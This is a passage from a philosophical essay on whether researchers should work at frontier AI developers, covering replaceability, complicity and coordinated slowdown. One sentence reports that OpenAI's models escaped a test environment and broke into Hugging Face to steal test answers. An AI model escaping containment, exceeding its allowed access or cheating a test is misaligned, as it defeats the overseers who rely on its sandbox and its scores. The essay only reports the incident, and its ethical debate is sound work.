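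This is a good argument against a badly designed promise. It is less reassuring about what Anthropic will do when a model is dangerous, because the old promise created that pressure by attaching a serious consequence to finding that a model was dangerous. Karnofsky accepts that a pause by Anthropic alone could be right in future, but says he can't specify the circumstances reliably enough to commit the company in advance. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. Karnofsky replies that the policy always allowed revisions, though he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

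Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similarly powerful model. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, and Anthropic can't yet match them. These exceptions follow from the worse-actor argument, because a delay would not help a careless rival in either case. But Karnofsky admits it is very hard to know what competitors' unreleased models can do or how well they are protected, so Anthropic may rarely be sure that either promise applies.

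### An employee's version

Joe Carlsmith (2025) had to decide whether Anthropic's case was good enough for him to join the company. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, mostly investigating the effects of advanced AI. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help design the character of its model, Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he wrote that technology like Anthropic's had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's entire future, and that Anthropic itself might play an important role in that.

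Carlsmith doesn't think medical or economic benefits justify developing superintelligence at the current level of risk. He thinks the only viable justifications appeal to the possibility that somebody else will develop it anyway. He adds that people can misuse this reason, for example by saying that others will build it and they want to be part of the action.

On balance, he expects Anthropic to do more good than harm. A frontier developer can study the most capable models, share evidence of danger with the public, and test safety practices that governments might later require. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, though he notes that the comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing. He is also wary of any argument that relies on the company doing the right thing when that would cripple its business.

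But Carlsmith thinks a person can be right to work for a harmful institution if their own work there does enough good, so his decision doesn't depend on the company's overall record. By default, an employee strengthens whatever the institution is already doing, and anyone who expects to have a different effect needs a specific reason. Carlsmith's reason is that he works on how Claude should behave. That reason doesn't apply to the Ruth who designs training runs, because her work mainly makes the models more capable.

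His essay is a good example of Wisor's expressive responsibility. Before starting the job, he said publicly that a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow any company, including Anthropic, to build superintelligence yet. He also supports a coordinated halt and says he would leave if he concluded that joining was a mistake. Money is a harder problem for him, because he planned to accept shares in Anthropic, at least at first, and admitted that they would give him a financial interest in decisions about safety. He intended to arrange his finances so that he could still afford to leave.

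### Taking the worse actor's place

If George takes the job, he keeps the zealous chemist out of the laboratory, because there is only one position. But when Anthropic trains a model, it doesn't stop OpenAI or anyone else from training theirs.

Wisor deliberately excludes cases like this. If many arms dealers are selling weapons in a war zone and each sale makes the war deadlier, a careful dealer who joins them only adds to the supply. If hundreds of companies are about to dump toxic waste in a river and any one of them could ruin it, a company that dumps its own waste doesn't stop the others from dumping theirs. Several developers building dangerous AI at once look more like these dealers and polluters than like George.

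Suppose that three companies are building advanced AI, and each has an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them causes one is about 14.3%. If a more careful company with a 2% chance joins them, the total rises to about 16%, because the newcomer adds its own risk without reducing the others'. To bring the total below the original 14.3%, it would have to get each rival's risk below about 4.4%. If the extra competition instead makes the rivals hurry and raises each one's risk to 6%, the total becomes about 18.6%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that a developer can be much safer than all its rivals and still make the world more dangerous.

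A careful company might do better than that in three ways. The first is to win. William Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years before resigning, describes the reasoning in *Principles for the AGI Race*. In his example, Alice does something that would otherwise be bad, because it improves her chance of beating Bob and she believes the world would be better off if she won. If the winner could prevent everyone else from building dangerous AI, Alice's victory would stop Bob from building it. But she would then have enormous power over everyone else, and one of Saunders's principles is not to give power to people nobody can hold to account.

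A careful company can also take customers, researchers and computer chips that would otherwise go to its rivals. This is closer to the Talisman case. If Anthropic closed, much of what it uses would probably go to other developers, some of them less careful. But that is mainly a reason for an existing company not to close. It doesn't show that Anthropic was right to enter the race, when its founders could have done other work.

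The last route is influence, which Anthropic relies on most. The company reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its own, and that governments in California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. When Amodei called for slower AI development in September 2026 and promised outside evaluators employee-like access, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly pledged to do the same, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*.

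This is evidence of influence, but it isn't clear how much of that influence required Anthropic to build frontier models. Karnofsky developed the idea of these scaling policies in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and promoted it to companies before he worked at Anthropic. But he has found that it is much easier to get governments to require something developers already do than something nobody has tried. A developer can put an outsider's idea into practice and show that it is affordable.

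Any benefit must be weighed against the speed and competition that the company adds. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, a critical history, points out that Amodei, Kaplan and other future Anthropic founders helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI before they left. If that work sped up the race, they helped create the rivals whose carelessness became a reason for Anthropic to build. This doesn't settle what the company should do now, but it does mean that a careful developer can't treat the number and speed of its competitors as independent of its own choices.

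The worse-actor argument may therefore work better for an individual than for a company. If Ruth controls releases, she keeps a more reckless person out of that post, even if her employer doesn't keep any reckless company out of the market. She might then be right to stay at a company that should never have existed. But if her job is only to make its models more capable, being more careful than her replacement matters only if it changes what the company builds or releases.

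### When everyone's rival is worse

Rival developers may each believe that the others are worse. If they all keep building for that reason, the argument supports the race they all say they fear. The Business Times notes that critics have sometimes dismissed AI executives' warnings as attempts to present themselves as the technology's best stewards.

Wisor gives an older example of the same problem. Opponents of abolishing the British slave trade argued that other nations would simply take it over. William Pitt, then prime minister, disputed this prediction, replying that the French were busy with a rebellion in their Caribbean colony and that other countries lacked the money to expand. He also objected to waiting even if the prediction was true, asking whether such an evil could ever end if every nation waited for all the others to agree.

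However, even if every developer uses this argument, some of them may be right. If we ranked developers from the most to the least careful, every company except the last would have at least one worse rival, though only the most careful could truthfully say that all its rivals were worse. Whether a company improves things by building depends on which rival it displaces. If the second most careful company takes business from the most careful, it makes things worse, no matter how many reckless companies rank below it.

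How much worse the other developer would be also matters. Suppose two companies could build a system but only one of them will, and that it has a 10% chance of killing eight billion people if the more careful company builds it and a 12% chance if the other does. The expected number of deaths is 800 million if the careful company builds it and 960 million if the other does. For a consequentialist, that difference of 160 million is an overwhelming reason for the careful company to go ahead. But proportionally, it is the same as the difference between a commander killing 1,000 villagers and his deputy killing 1,200. It is unclear from Wisor's theory whether a difference of that proportion is enough. And if racing makes the careful company neglect safety until its own risk reaches 12%, its advantage disappears.

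Saunders therefore wants developers to weigh how bad a rival's victory would be against the danger of the race itself. He thinks some Western developers would handle dangerous AI more responsibly than others, but he is unsure how large the difference is and expects it could change. The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and error) after its own security incidents. A company that once seemed reckless may become more careful, or the reverse. On China, Saunders fears an authoritarian state developing dangerous technology, but he is more afraid that both sides will cut corners on safety.

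He also warns against "racing your own shadow", or assuming that a rival is close without checking. Before a company imposes a serious risk on others, he wants overwhelming evidence that the benefits outweigh it. Benefits 10% larger than the risk wouldn't satisfy him, but benefits ten times as large might. He also wants people without a financial stake to help judge the evidence. These are sensible tests for a worse-actor argument, because the developers best placed to compare themselves with their rivals also have the most to gain from concluding that their rivals are worse.

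Saunders asks participants in a race to write down in advance what would make them stop, such as a comfortable lead or a change in who their rivals are. A company that stops could keep its staff working on making its existing models more reliable instead of building more capable ones. For individual employees, the warning signs include being unable to get important information, seeing bad decisions go uncorrected and losing trust in leaders whom nobody can hold to account. When these appear, he thinks the safest default is to leave. At OpenAI, he proposed changes, felt that the people in power ignored him, and eventually resigned. The chief executive could overrule the company's safety advisers, and Saunders saw almost no serious attempt to find an alternative to racing.

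## The argument for refusing whatever others do

Williams thought George should turn down the job at the weapons laboratory, even though a keener chemist would take it. George would not have to show that refusing made the world better, because he would be responsible for the weapons he made in a way he would not be for the other chemist's. The argument that a researcher should refuse whatever others do starts from this difference between one's own acts and other people's.

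Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021), another set of class notes, distinguishes two complaints Williams made about utilitarianism, the kind of consequentialism that aims at the greatest total welfare. One is that it makes people responsible for too much, including what others do. If George declines and the keen chemist invents a new nerve gas, a utilitarian counts that gas against George as if he had made it. The other, which Williams stressed more, is that nobody can always think like a utilitarian and keep their integrity.

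For Bernard Williams, integrity meant living by one's deepest commitments. George's opposition to chemical weapons is part of who he is, but a utilitarian counts it only as a source of distress, to be weighed against his salary and the other man's zeal. If George takes the job and the keen chemist then gets a better offer elsewhere, utilitarianism implies that George should resign, because a milder person would replace him. If the offer falls through, he should return. The course of George's life would then depend on the other man's career and hardly at all on George's own convictions.

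Williams allowed that it may sometimes be right to do something terrible. In a companion story, Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captured villagers. If Jim shoots one of them, the captain will free the rest. Williams thought that Jim should probably shoot, but he objected to any theory that made this obvious.

If an equally careful colleague would replace Ruth, she can't claim to be saving nineteen people. Her situation is closer to a variation by the philosopher Victor Tadros, which the political theorist James Christensen discusses in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*. The soldier intends to kill only one villager. If Jim kills that villager instead, the soldier will give him some jellybeans that would otherwise go to waste. The villager would be no worse off, yet Tadros thinks it is surely wrong for Jim to shoot. Ruth's salary corresponds to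 the jellybeans. But Christensen points out an important difference between Jim and arms exporters. Jim has to intend the death to get his reward, whereas they would be just as rich if nobody ever fired the weapons. Ruth, too, would prefer that her model never hurt anyone. The story therefore shows that "it would have happened anyway" is not always enough to justify an act, but it doesn't show that this defense fails for Ruth.

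### Clean hands

Glover named the Solzhenitsyn principle after the Russian novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said in his *Nobel Lecture* (1972) that a lie might come into the world and even dominate it, "but not through me". Glover points out that a person can hold this principle and still judge outcomes by their consequences, while refusing to be the one who brings the bad outcome about. He thinks this is better than a list of absolute prohibitions, which would have to cover chemical weapons, arms sales and more, with no clear test for what belonged on it.

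But Glover rejects the principle too. When the side effects favour taking the weapons job, a scientist who refuses keeps his hands clean while other people suffer for it. Glover compares him with an old woman in *The Brothers Karamazov* whose one good deed was to give a beggar an onion. An angel uses the onion to pull her out of a lake of fire. When other sinners catch hold of her, she kicks them away, shouting that it is her onion, and it breaks. Glover also thinks the principle relies on a doubtful distinction between acts and omissions. If the soldier will shoot the same villager anyway, he does not see why pulling the trigger yourself is so much worse than deliberately leaving it to the soldier.

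Glover suspects that people accept the principle because they admire those who live by it. If Jim said he couldn't bring himself to shoot, Glover would see a splendid trait that had too strong a hold on him. But if Jim said he had read an interesting article by Bernard Williams and must preserve his integrity even though nineteen more people would die, Glover would be reminded of the onion.

Williams replied in *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence* (1976) that a refusal is self-indulgent when it is motivated by concern with one's own virtue in place of concern for other people. A man may act recklessly because he loves Isolde, or because he likes to see himself as a great Tristan. Utilitarians can be vain in the same way. A researcher who stays at a frontier developer because she enjoys being the responsible one is as open to the charge as a colleague who leaves to feel pure.

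Williams thinks "not through me" doesn't express a motive. Someone who says it must have some other reason for refusing, which could be pride or fear of contamination, or just as easily horror at the deaths. Integrity isn't a motive either. People show it when they act on what they care about most, and they needn't be thinking about themselves. If Ruth resigns because of the people her model might kill, she is thinking about them, as she should be.

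He also doubted that Glover could so easily admire the person while condemning the act. Anyone who wants the world to contain people who recoil from making nerve gas can't expect them to stop recoiling whenever the consequences favor making it. When such a person refuses, he is reasoning in keeping with his character, not carelessly.

This is a good answer about motives, but it doesn't address the complaint that refusing harms other people. If Jim refuses, nineteen villagers he could have saved die, even if he refuses out of compassion. However, the complaint has force only when the refusal does harm someone. If Ruth's replacement is just like her, her refusal harms nobody, and a consequentialist who says her work makes no difference can't also say her refusal is selfish. If she controls releases and her successor would be reckless, her refusal may do great harm to other people.

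### Refusing to share what one knows

In January 1947 the *Atlantic Monthly* published "A Scientist Rebels", a letter by Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Wiener had spent part of the war working out how to predict a plane's path for anti-aircraft guns. A researcher on a guided-missile project had asked him for a copy of a wartime paper, and he refused. He wrote that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki scientists could no longer assume that sharing information was innocent, and that the only practical use of guided missiles was to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately. He added that he did not expect to publish any future work that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".

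Wiener knew that refusing to send the paper wouldn't stop anyone. It belonged to the government, and he told the researcher to ask for it there. He called his protest "pro forma", but he was glad of the chance to raise the question where other scientists would read it. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, by contrast, had left the atomic bomb project quietly in 1944. Wiener's refusal made almost no difference to the missile, but his promise about future work could have made more, since nobody else had that work to hand over.

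The philosopher John Forge turned a similar conviction into a general case against weapons research in *Designed to Kill* (2012). Weapons researchers create the means to harm people, and Forge holds that this needs a justification just as harming them does. He argues that defending her country against an aggressor doesn't give a designer that justification, because designs outlast the wars that prompted them. She can't know who will build her weapon in thirty years or whom they will use it on, so she can't promise that its uses will be just. Mikhail Kalashnikov designed his rifle for the Soviet army, and guerrillas, child soldiers and criminals have since carried it all over the world. Forge concludes that weapons research is wrong even in a good cause, a demanding position that also condemns people who design weapons to stop an invasion.

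Part of Forge's case carries over to AI. A trained model is a set of files that a thief can copy, and a training method can't be withdrawn once it is published. But Forge's argument starts from the fact that weapons are made to do harm, which isn't true of AI models. Ruth's employer hopes its next model will help cure diseases, and would say the model is more like a powerful new medicine with a dangerous side effect than like a nerve gas.

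A dying patient might reasonably take a medicine that had a one-in-ten chance of killing her. It would still be wrong for her doctor to put it in the town's water supply, even if it would cure many of the people who drank it. Like the townspeople, the people a frontier model might kill have not agreed to the risk, and most of them are not dying.

Still, people impose small risks on strangers whenever they drive, and hardly anyone thinks they must all stop. The benefits of AI therefore change the argument for refusing. Forge's weapons designer should refuse whatever the odds, but whether Ruth should refuse depends on how likely she thinks a catastrophe is. If she honestly believed the chance was one in a billion, the cures AI might bring could justify her work.

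### Taking part without making a difference

Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, but he had trouble saying whose acts belonged to the set. The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), says this depends on what people intend.

Kutz's central example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945, which he regards as inhumane and strategically worthless. About 8,000 airmen took part, and the firestorm would have been much the same without any one of them. Each could truthfully tell a survivor that he had not caused her suffering, but Kutz thinks each is accountable to her anyway. His Complicity Principle, which Herlinde Pauer-Studer quotes in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (2018), is that I am accountable for a wrong or harm in which I intentionally participate, "independently of the actual difference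 I make".

Kutz explains the idea with a picnic. I buy the wine and you buy the cheese. Neither purchase is a picnic by itself, but we each went shopping for the sake of one, and afterwards each of us can say "we had a picnic". In the same way, an airman who sets out to do his part in a raid makes its goal his own. What the other crews do carries out his will as well as theirs, so he is an author of what they all do together.

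He is less guilty than the commander who ordered the raid, but as *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* explains, he has a lasting connection to the firestorm that someone at home in Iowa lacks. He ought to regret the raid, remember it and examine his part in it, and perhaps actively support peace with Germany after the war. Something would be wrong with him if he shrugged and said that just as many people would have died anyway.

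On this account, Ruth's 200 potential replacements are irrelevant. She designs training runs so that her company can train its model. If training it is a grave wrong, she is one of the people who commit it.

John Gardner, another legal philosopher, disagreed with Kutz about complicity. In *Complicity and Causality* (2007), he argued that an accomplice must contribute to the wrong, so a person whose encouragement has no effect on a kidnapper has tried to be an accomplice and failed. But like Kutz, he rejected the excuse that somebody else would have done it, which he called the arms dealer's defence.

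Gardner argued that the dealer, by trading, adds his own deals and prevents the deals his competitors would otherwise have made. He can't treat the two as cancelling out, because only the deals he made are his to justify. He may cite the ones he prevented only if preventing them was his reason for trading, which it plainly wasn't. Similarly, Ruth can't defend her work by pointing to what her replacement would have done unless she took the job to keep the replacement out of it. Even then, she would need to show that keeping that person out did some good.

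In his reply, *Causeless complicity* (2007), Kutz considers the American government lawyers who wrote memoranda defending harsh interrogations after the September 2001 attacks. Officials would probably have carried out much of the abuse without the memoranda, and some of it may have preceded them. Kutz still thinks the lawyers were complicit. For him, it is enough that help of that kind could have made a difference, as when someone gives a burglar a spare set of tools in case the first set breaks.

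The dispute hardly matters for Ruth. Her designs go into the model, so she contributes to it in Gardner's sense, even though someone else could have made the same contribution. The dispute matters more for a colleague whose project the company abandons, or for an engineer the company keeps on standby and never uses.

A bigger difficulty is that people can only be complicit in something wrong. An airman who helps to bomb an arms factory in a just war has also joined in a collective act, but he has done nothing wrong. Kutz's principle can spread responsibility for a wrong among the people who commit it, but it can't show that a frontier developer is doing wrong. If Anthropic is right to build because worse companies would otherwise lead AI development, its staff are taking part in something permissible.

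So the refuser has to answer the worse-actor argument, which Gardner's own view seems to support in an extreme case. He imagines kidnappers who will have fifty planes flown into fifty skyscrapers unless he flies one plane into one. His sympathies are with people who think he should care as much about preventing the fifty crashes as about not causing the one. If they are right, "whatever others do" is too strong when taken literally. But flying the one plane reliably prevents the fifty crashes, whereas training a careful model doesn't stop rivals from training careless ones.

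### What the work expresses

In 2014 police in Hong Kong used British-made tear gas on pro-democracy protesters. Philip Hammond, then Britain's foreign secretary, called this "a rather immaterial point", since the police could have bought the gas from the United States. Christensen calls this reasoning the inconsequence argument. He objects that a sale can wrong people through what it communicates to them, even if it doesn't increase the amount of gas police use.

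In *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes*, a short version of his case, Christensen distinguishes between two kinds of exporter. An unconditional exporter would sell even if the sale made things worse for the regime's victims, which is callous. A conditional exporter sells only after concluding that it won't, but the victims don't know this. They see a foreign government arming their oppressors, and they may reasonably conclude that it doesn't care what happens to them. Christensen compares an employer who turns down a black applicant because someone else is better qualified, but unintentionally sends an insulting message by behaving in a way that makes the applicant reasonably suspect racism.

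Insults also add up, whereas one arms sale often replaces another. If a dictator buys his tear gas from Britain, he won't buy the same supply from the United States. But if ten governments invite him to arms fairs, each one insults his victims again by treating them as though they don't count. Christensen thinks even a consequentialist has to take these insults into account, because they leave the victims worse off.

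It's harder to see Ruth's work as an insult. Most of the people her model might kill will never hear of her, and she and her children are in as much danger as those people. The charge of insult fits public acts better, as when a celebrated researcher joins a company whose own leaders say its technology could kill everyone. Even then, the insult matters much less than the danger. It could decide the matter only if everything else were equal, but everything else is equal if the replaceability argument is right.

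The distinction between the two exporters still gives Ruth a way to test her motives. She can ask whether she would leave if she learned that nobody could replace her. If she wouldn't, the 200 candidates were never her reason for staying. Christensen also imagines an official who approves an arms sale without looking at the evidence, which would have shown that the sale made no difference. The official turns out to be right, but in a sense he still seems to have acted wrongly, because he didn't check. A researcher who says that someone else would do her job, but has never asked how long the last vacancy stayed open, is in much the same position.

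### How much taking part is too much

If Ruth is complicit because she takes part, it isn't obvious who else is. The company's cooks feed its researchers, and its subscribers pay for the next model. A principle that condemned all of them would be hard to take seriously, but if each person could decide where participation begins, anyone could excuse themselves.

The philosophers Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin grade people's involvement in a wrong. According to *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, people are most deeply involved when they share both the plan and the act. Those who share a plan but do different parts of it are co-operating, and those who follow a plan that others made are collaborating. People who contribute to a wrong without joining in it are less involved. People who merely condone it, or associate with the wrongdoers, may be behaving badly but are not complicit, because they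 contribute nothing. The boundaries are blurred, but some cases still fall clearly on one side.

For AI, it makes sense to ask whether a person shares the developer's plan, how directly their work makes the model more capable, and whether the work has some other use. Ruth is a researcher in pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of text and other data. She shares the plan, and her designs serve only to make the model more capable, so few people are more involved than she is.

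A safety researcher at the same company is a participant too. She wants the model to be safe, but the company also needs it to be safe enough to sell, and the release may depend on her work. She differs from Ruth in having a better chance of justifying her part. If her findings can delay a release, or if she publishes methods that every developer can use, she may prevent more harm than she helps to cause. If the company ignores her warnings and uses her work to reassure the public, her position is not much better than Ruth's. Gardner notes that it is tricky to say whether "complicity" means a contribution that needs justifying or one that lacks a justification. In the second sense, a safety researcher who does enough good isn't complicit.

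Kutz describes an engineer whose position resembles a chip designer's. The engineer designs control modules for a large company, which puts them in consumer products and, he has reason to believe, in land mines for export to poor countries. Kutz considers him complicit even if he dislikes the company's aims, because he works with it constantly. That seems harsh on someone who designs general-purpose chips, most of which will never train a frontier model. Aaron Fichtelberg (2006) is more lenient toward engineers in the arms industry. He holds them responsible for which company they work for, whom it sells to and what kinds of weapon they develop, but not for an army's decision to use a normal weapon on civilians. By that standard, the designer of a general-purpose chip bears little responsibility. One who tailors a chip to a particular developer's next training run knows the plan and is helping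 to carry it out, so she is nearly as responsible as Ruth.

An academic who publishes a cheaper way to train models may not share anyone's plan, because both frontier developers and safety researchers with small budgets can use the method. The academic's funding may change this. Kutz describes Miriam, a researcher with pacifist leanings whose university laboratory takes Defense Department money to develop a technology that will probably end up in weapons. She says that she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work there makes sense only as part of the department's project, and that at some level she must know it.

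Pauer-Studer thinks this gives Miriam too easy a way out, since some people deceive themselves without strain. She would ask instead whether Miriam's description of her work is consistent with the aims and rules of the institution it serves. A basketball player may commit fouls, but he can't reject the rules of basketball and still call himself a player. Similarly, a professor paid by a frontier developer to speed up its training can't coherently claim to be doing disinterested science.

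Without such ties, the academic is the least complicit of the four, but may not do the least harm. Ruth's design helps one company, while a published method helps every developer, including the most reckless. Wiener responded to this problem by no longer publishing such work.

### Bengio's letter

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He addressed it to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work.

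He began with his own case. For years he had played down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm. This was motivated reasoning, "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could go on doing work he loved. He told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that other people would find the fixes in time. When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, he could no longer believe this. He wrote that he then felt he had no choice but to devote his life to reducing the risks, language similar to Hinton's but used for the opposite decision.

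Bengio's confession bears on how far researchers should trust their own excuses, though it isn't evidence that AI is dangerous. He was well placed to judge the risks of his own field, and by his account he still believed what suited him. "Someone else would do it" and "I am more careful than they are" are both hard to check, and both let a person keep an interesting and well-paid job. A researcher who finds either claim convincing has reason to ask someone with nothing to gain whether it is true.

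Bengio considered two race arguments: that China must not be the first to build AI that can improve itself, and that each American company must build it before the others because only that company would use it morally. He rejected both, arguing that neither country and none of the companies is prepared to build such AI safely. This is a good reply if the main danger is losing control of the system, since careful owners don't make an AI that nobody can control any safer. It is less convincing if some developers, though unprepared, are noticeably less likely than others to lose control, or if the worry is what a government would do with an AI that obeyed it.

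Bengio also wrote that no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable. Taken strictly, that would forbid almost any work on advanced AI, including his own. LawZero, the non-profit he founded in Montreal in 2025, is trying to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it, and he told his readers that it lacked time and "people like you", so he was recruiting as well as advising. But the offer of work strengthens his case, because it answers Glover's question about what a scientist who refuses would do instead.

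Bengio did not condemn those who stay, and said there were "real reasons to continue", above all that insiders have far more information and resources than the public and can use them for good. He objected that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough, and sometimes conflicted with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. This objection is about results, so a safety researcher who had delayed a dangerous release could fairly dispute it in her own case. It is harder to dispute for the colleagues Jacob Coxon described after leaving Anthropic, in remarks Bengio quotes. Coxon said they had accepted that the race was happening, kept their heads down and tried to make their own work as safe as possible, even if they thought there was a decent chance of everything spiralling out of control.

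## The argument that researchers can stop only together

In July 2026, before he resigned from Anthropic, Jacob Coxon joined more than a thousand other employees of frontier developers in signing a public statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a comment beside his name that the world was in a race towards an intelligence explosion, in which AI builds better AI in a runaway loop. He argued that going slower would give people time to make it go well, but that nobody was willing to stop alone, so "we must coordinate to slow down the race".

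Someone who holds this position can agree with Bengio that the work is dangerous and also accept that Ruth's resignation would change very little. On this view, Ruth's duty is to help bring about a halt that binds her rivals as well as her employer.

### What the signers asked for

In a short statement on the Pacing the Frontier website (2026), the signers say that AI could make the future dramatically better, but that this is not guaranteed. The leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and the signers see a real risk that AI's capabilities will then grow faster than people can understand or control. Society may need extra time to deal with new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. But every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to deliberately slow all frontier AI development.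 The signers therefore ask only that the US government support an international effort to develop those tools.

The signers don't ask anyone to pause or slow down now. They don't describe the tools or say who should decide when to use them, and they promise nothing about their own work. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said they wanted to be able to pause later rather than to pause now (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

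The statement appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a test. It had 1,134 signers on the first day, according to Stan (2026) in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The count soon rose to 1,171, and the programmer Simon Willison later recorded 1,324. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. They also included Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic and so does much the same work as Ruth.

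Of the first 1,134 signers, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta, according to akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an unofficial copy of the list. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a rough estimate that the signers made up about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

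The signers disagreed about how dangerous the situation was. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the pace was dangerous yet. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, also of Anthropic, called the industry's project "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do". Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon need an internationally coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. Danny Sawyer of Google feared that an attempt to set the pace could do more harm than good, but he preferred a planned attempt to a panicked one.

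John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that developers may need to coordinate. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose Ruth and all her colleagues privately think the race is too fast, but each believes the others are content. Each keeps quiet, and so looks content to the others. A public list of names can end that misunderstanding even if nobody learns anything new about AI from it.

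Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the wording was too soft. He wrote that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90%. He argued that if experts disagreed this way about the safety of a bridge, the authorities would close it at once, and its engineers would look bad if they began a joint statement by praising the better commutes it might bring. Mowshowitz also wanted stronger language, but defended the vagueness because it let people sign without agreeing on the size of the danger. The vagueness probably explains the number of signatures, but it also means that readers can learn little from a signature about what the signer would be willing to give up.

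### The problem of many hands

The signers face a difficulty that the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), he observed that so many officials contribute to a government decision in so many ways that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible.

One example in Thompson's *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014) is the 2010 explosion of an oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico, which killed 11 workers and spilled nearly five million barrels of oil. People usually respond to such a disaster by blaming whoever was in charge or the whole organisation. Thompson thinks both responses let people off too easily. A leader who "takes responsibility" often suffers few consequences, and people tend to stop looking for anyone else who was at fault. Blaming only the organisation makes no distinction between a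 reckless manager and a careful welder.

Thompson would rather describe the failure more precisely. Perhaps nobody caused the whole spill, but particular people skipped the usual safety precautions. An executive who didn't foresee that a certain team would do so may still be at fault, if such lapses are common enough that any competent manager would guard against them. But Thompson accepts that even when everyone is blamed fairly, the blame may add up to much less than the harm. He therefore wants organisations to put named people in charge of finding and correcting structural faults, so that everyone knows whom to hold responsible if they neglect this.

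A frontier developer has many hands in Thompson's sense, since a model depends on Ruth's designs and the work of hundreds of others. A developer at least has directors, but nobody is in charge of the race between developers, and each company can say that it is only responding to the others. Asking governments to build the means of setting a common pace amounts to asking for somebody to be in charge. If the feared catastrophe is extinction, somebody has to be in charge beforehand, because nobody would be left to hold an inquiry afterwards.

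### A duty to form a group

The philosopher Holly Lawford-Smith argues in *What 'We'?* (2015) that a scattered set of people can't make a decision or carry one out, so it can't have a duty to do either. On this view, AI researchers as a group have no duty to stop.

Lawford-Smith imagines three friends who come across a broken-down car on a slope. It will start only if all three push, but two of them dislike the driver and go to sit by the road. The third friend has no duty to push alone, which would be useless, but she should push if the other two are willing. Until then, Lawford-Smith thinks, people in her position should signal that they will act if others do, try to persuade those who are reluctant, and be ready to start the joint action once enough people have signalled. Lawford-Smith calls these duties to collectivise. They often take very little effort, since signalling might require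 only a nod or adding a name to an online list.

In *The Tripartite Model*, Stephanie Collins (2019) distinguishes three kinds of group. A collective, such as a company or a state, has a procedure for making decisions and can therefore have duties of its own. Its members must use their positions to help it do its duty. A coalition is a set of people who share a goal and are disposed to work together but have no such procedure. Any other set of people is a combination. In her view, coalitions and combinations have no duties of their own, but their members may have a duty to coordinate. Ruth would have duties of both kinds. She should press her employer to support a joint halt and look for people at other companies who want one.

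Igneski argues in *Collective Duties of Beneficence* that even an unorganised group can have a duty to prevent a harm, if it has the capacity to do so and its members know this or should. Igneski can therefore say that researchers who let a catastrophe happen failed together, while Lawford-Smith can say only that each of them failed to help organise. Before the catastrophe, Ruth should do much the same things on either view.

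The more important question is what excuses a researcher from stopping if the others won't join her. Aas (2015), in *Distributing Collective Obligation*, imagines the bodyguards of the Roman emperor Caligula, who could kill him together but not alone. They are under surveillance, so they can't conspire, and a guard who attacks alone will suffer horribly. No guard has to attack first. But Aas thinks a guard who wouldn't attack even if the others did is to blame, although he has the same doubts about his comrades as everyone else. To be excused, a guard must reasonably doubt that the others will act and also be ready to act if they do.

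The philosopher Robert Goodin reached a similar conclusion in *Excused by the unwillingness of others?* (2012). Other people's unwillingness excuses you only if you are willing yourself, so people who are all unwilling can't use one another as an excuse. "Nobody else will stop" is a good excuse for Ruth only if she would stop when the others did.

### Ten researchers and a threshold of six

Researchers who are willing to stop may never do so if each waits for someone else to go first. Two researchers who each sincerely say "I'll stop when you've stopped" could keep working forever. A pledge to stop once enough people have signed avoids this problem, because everyone can sign before anyone stops.

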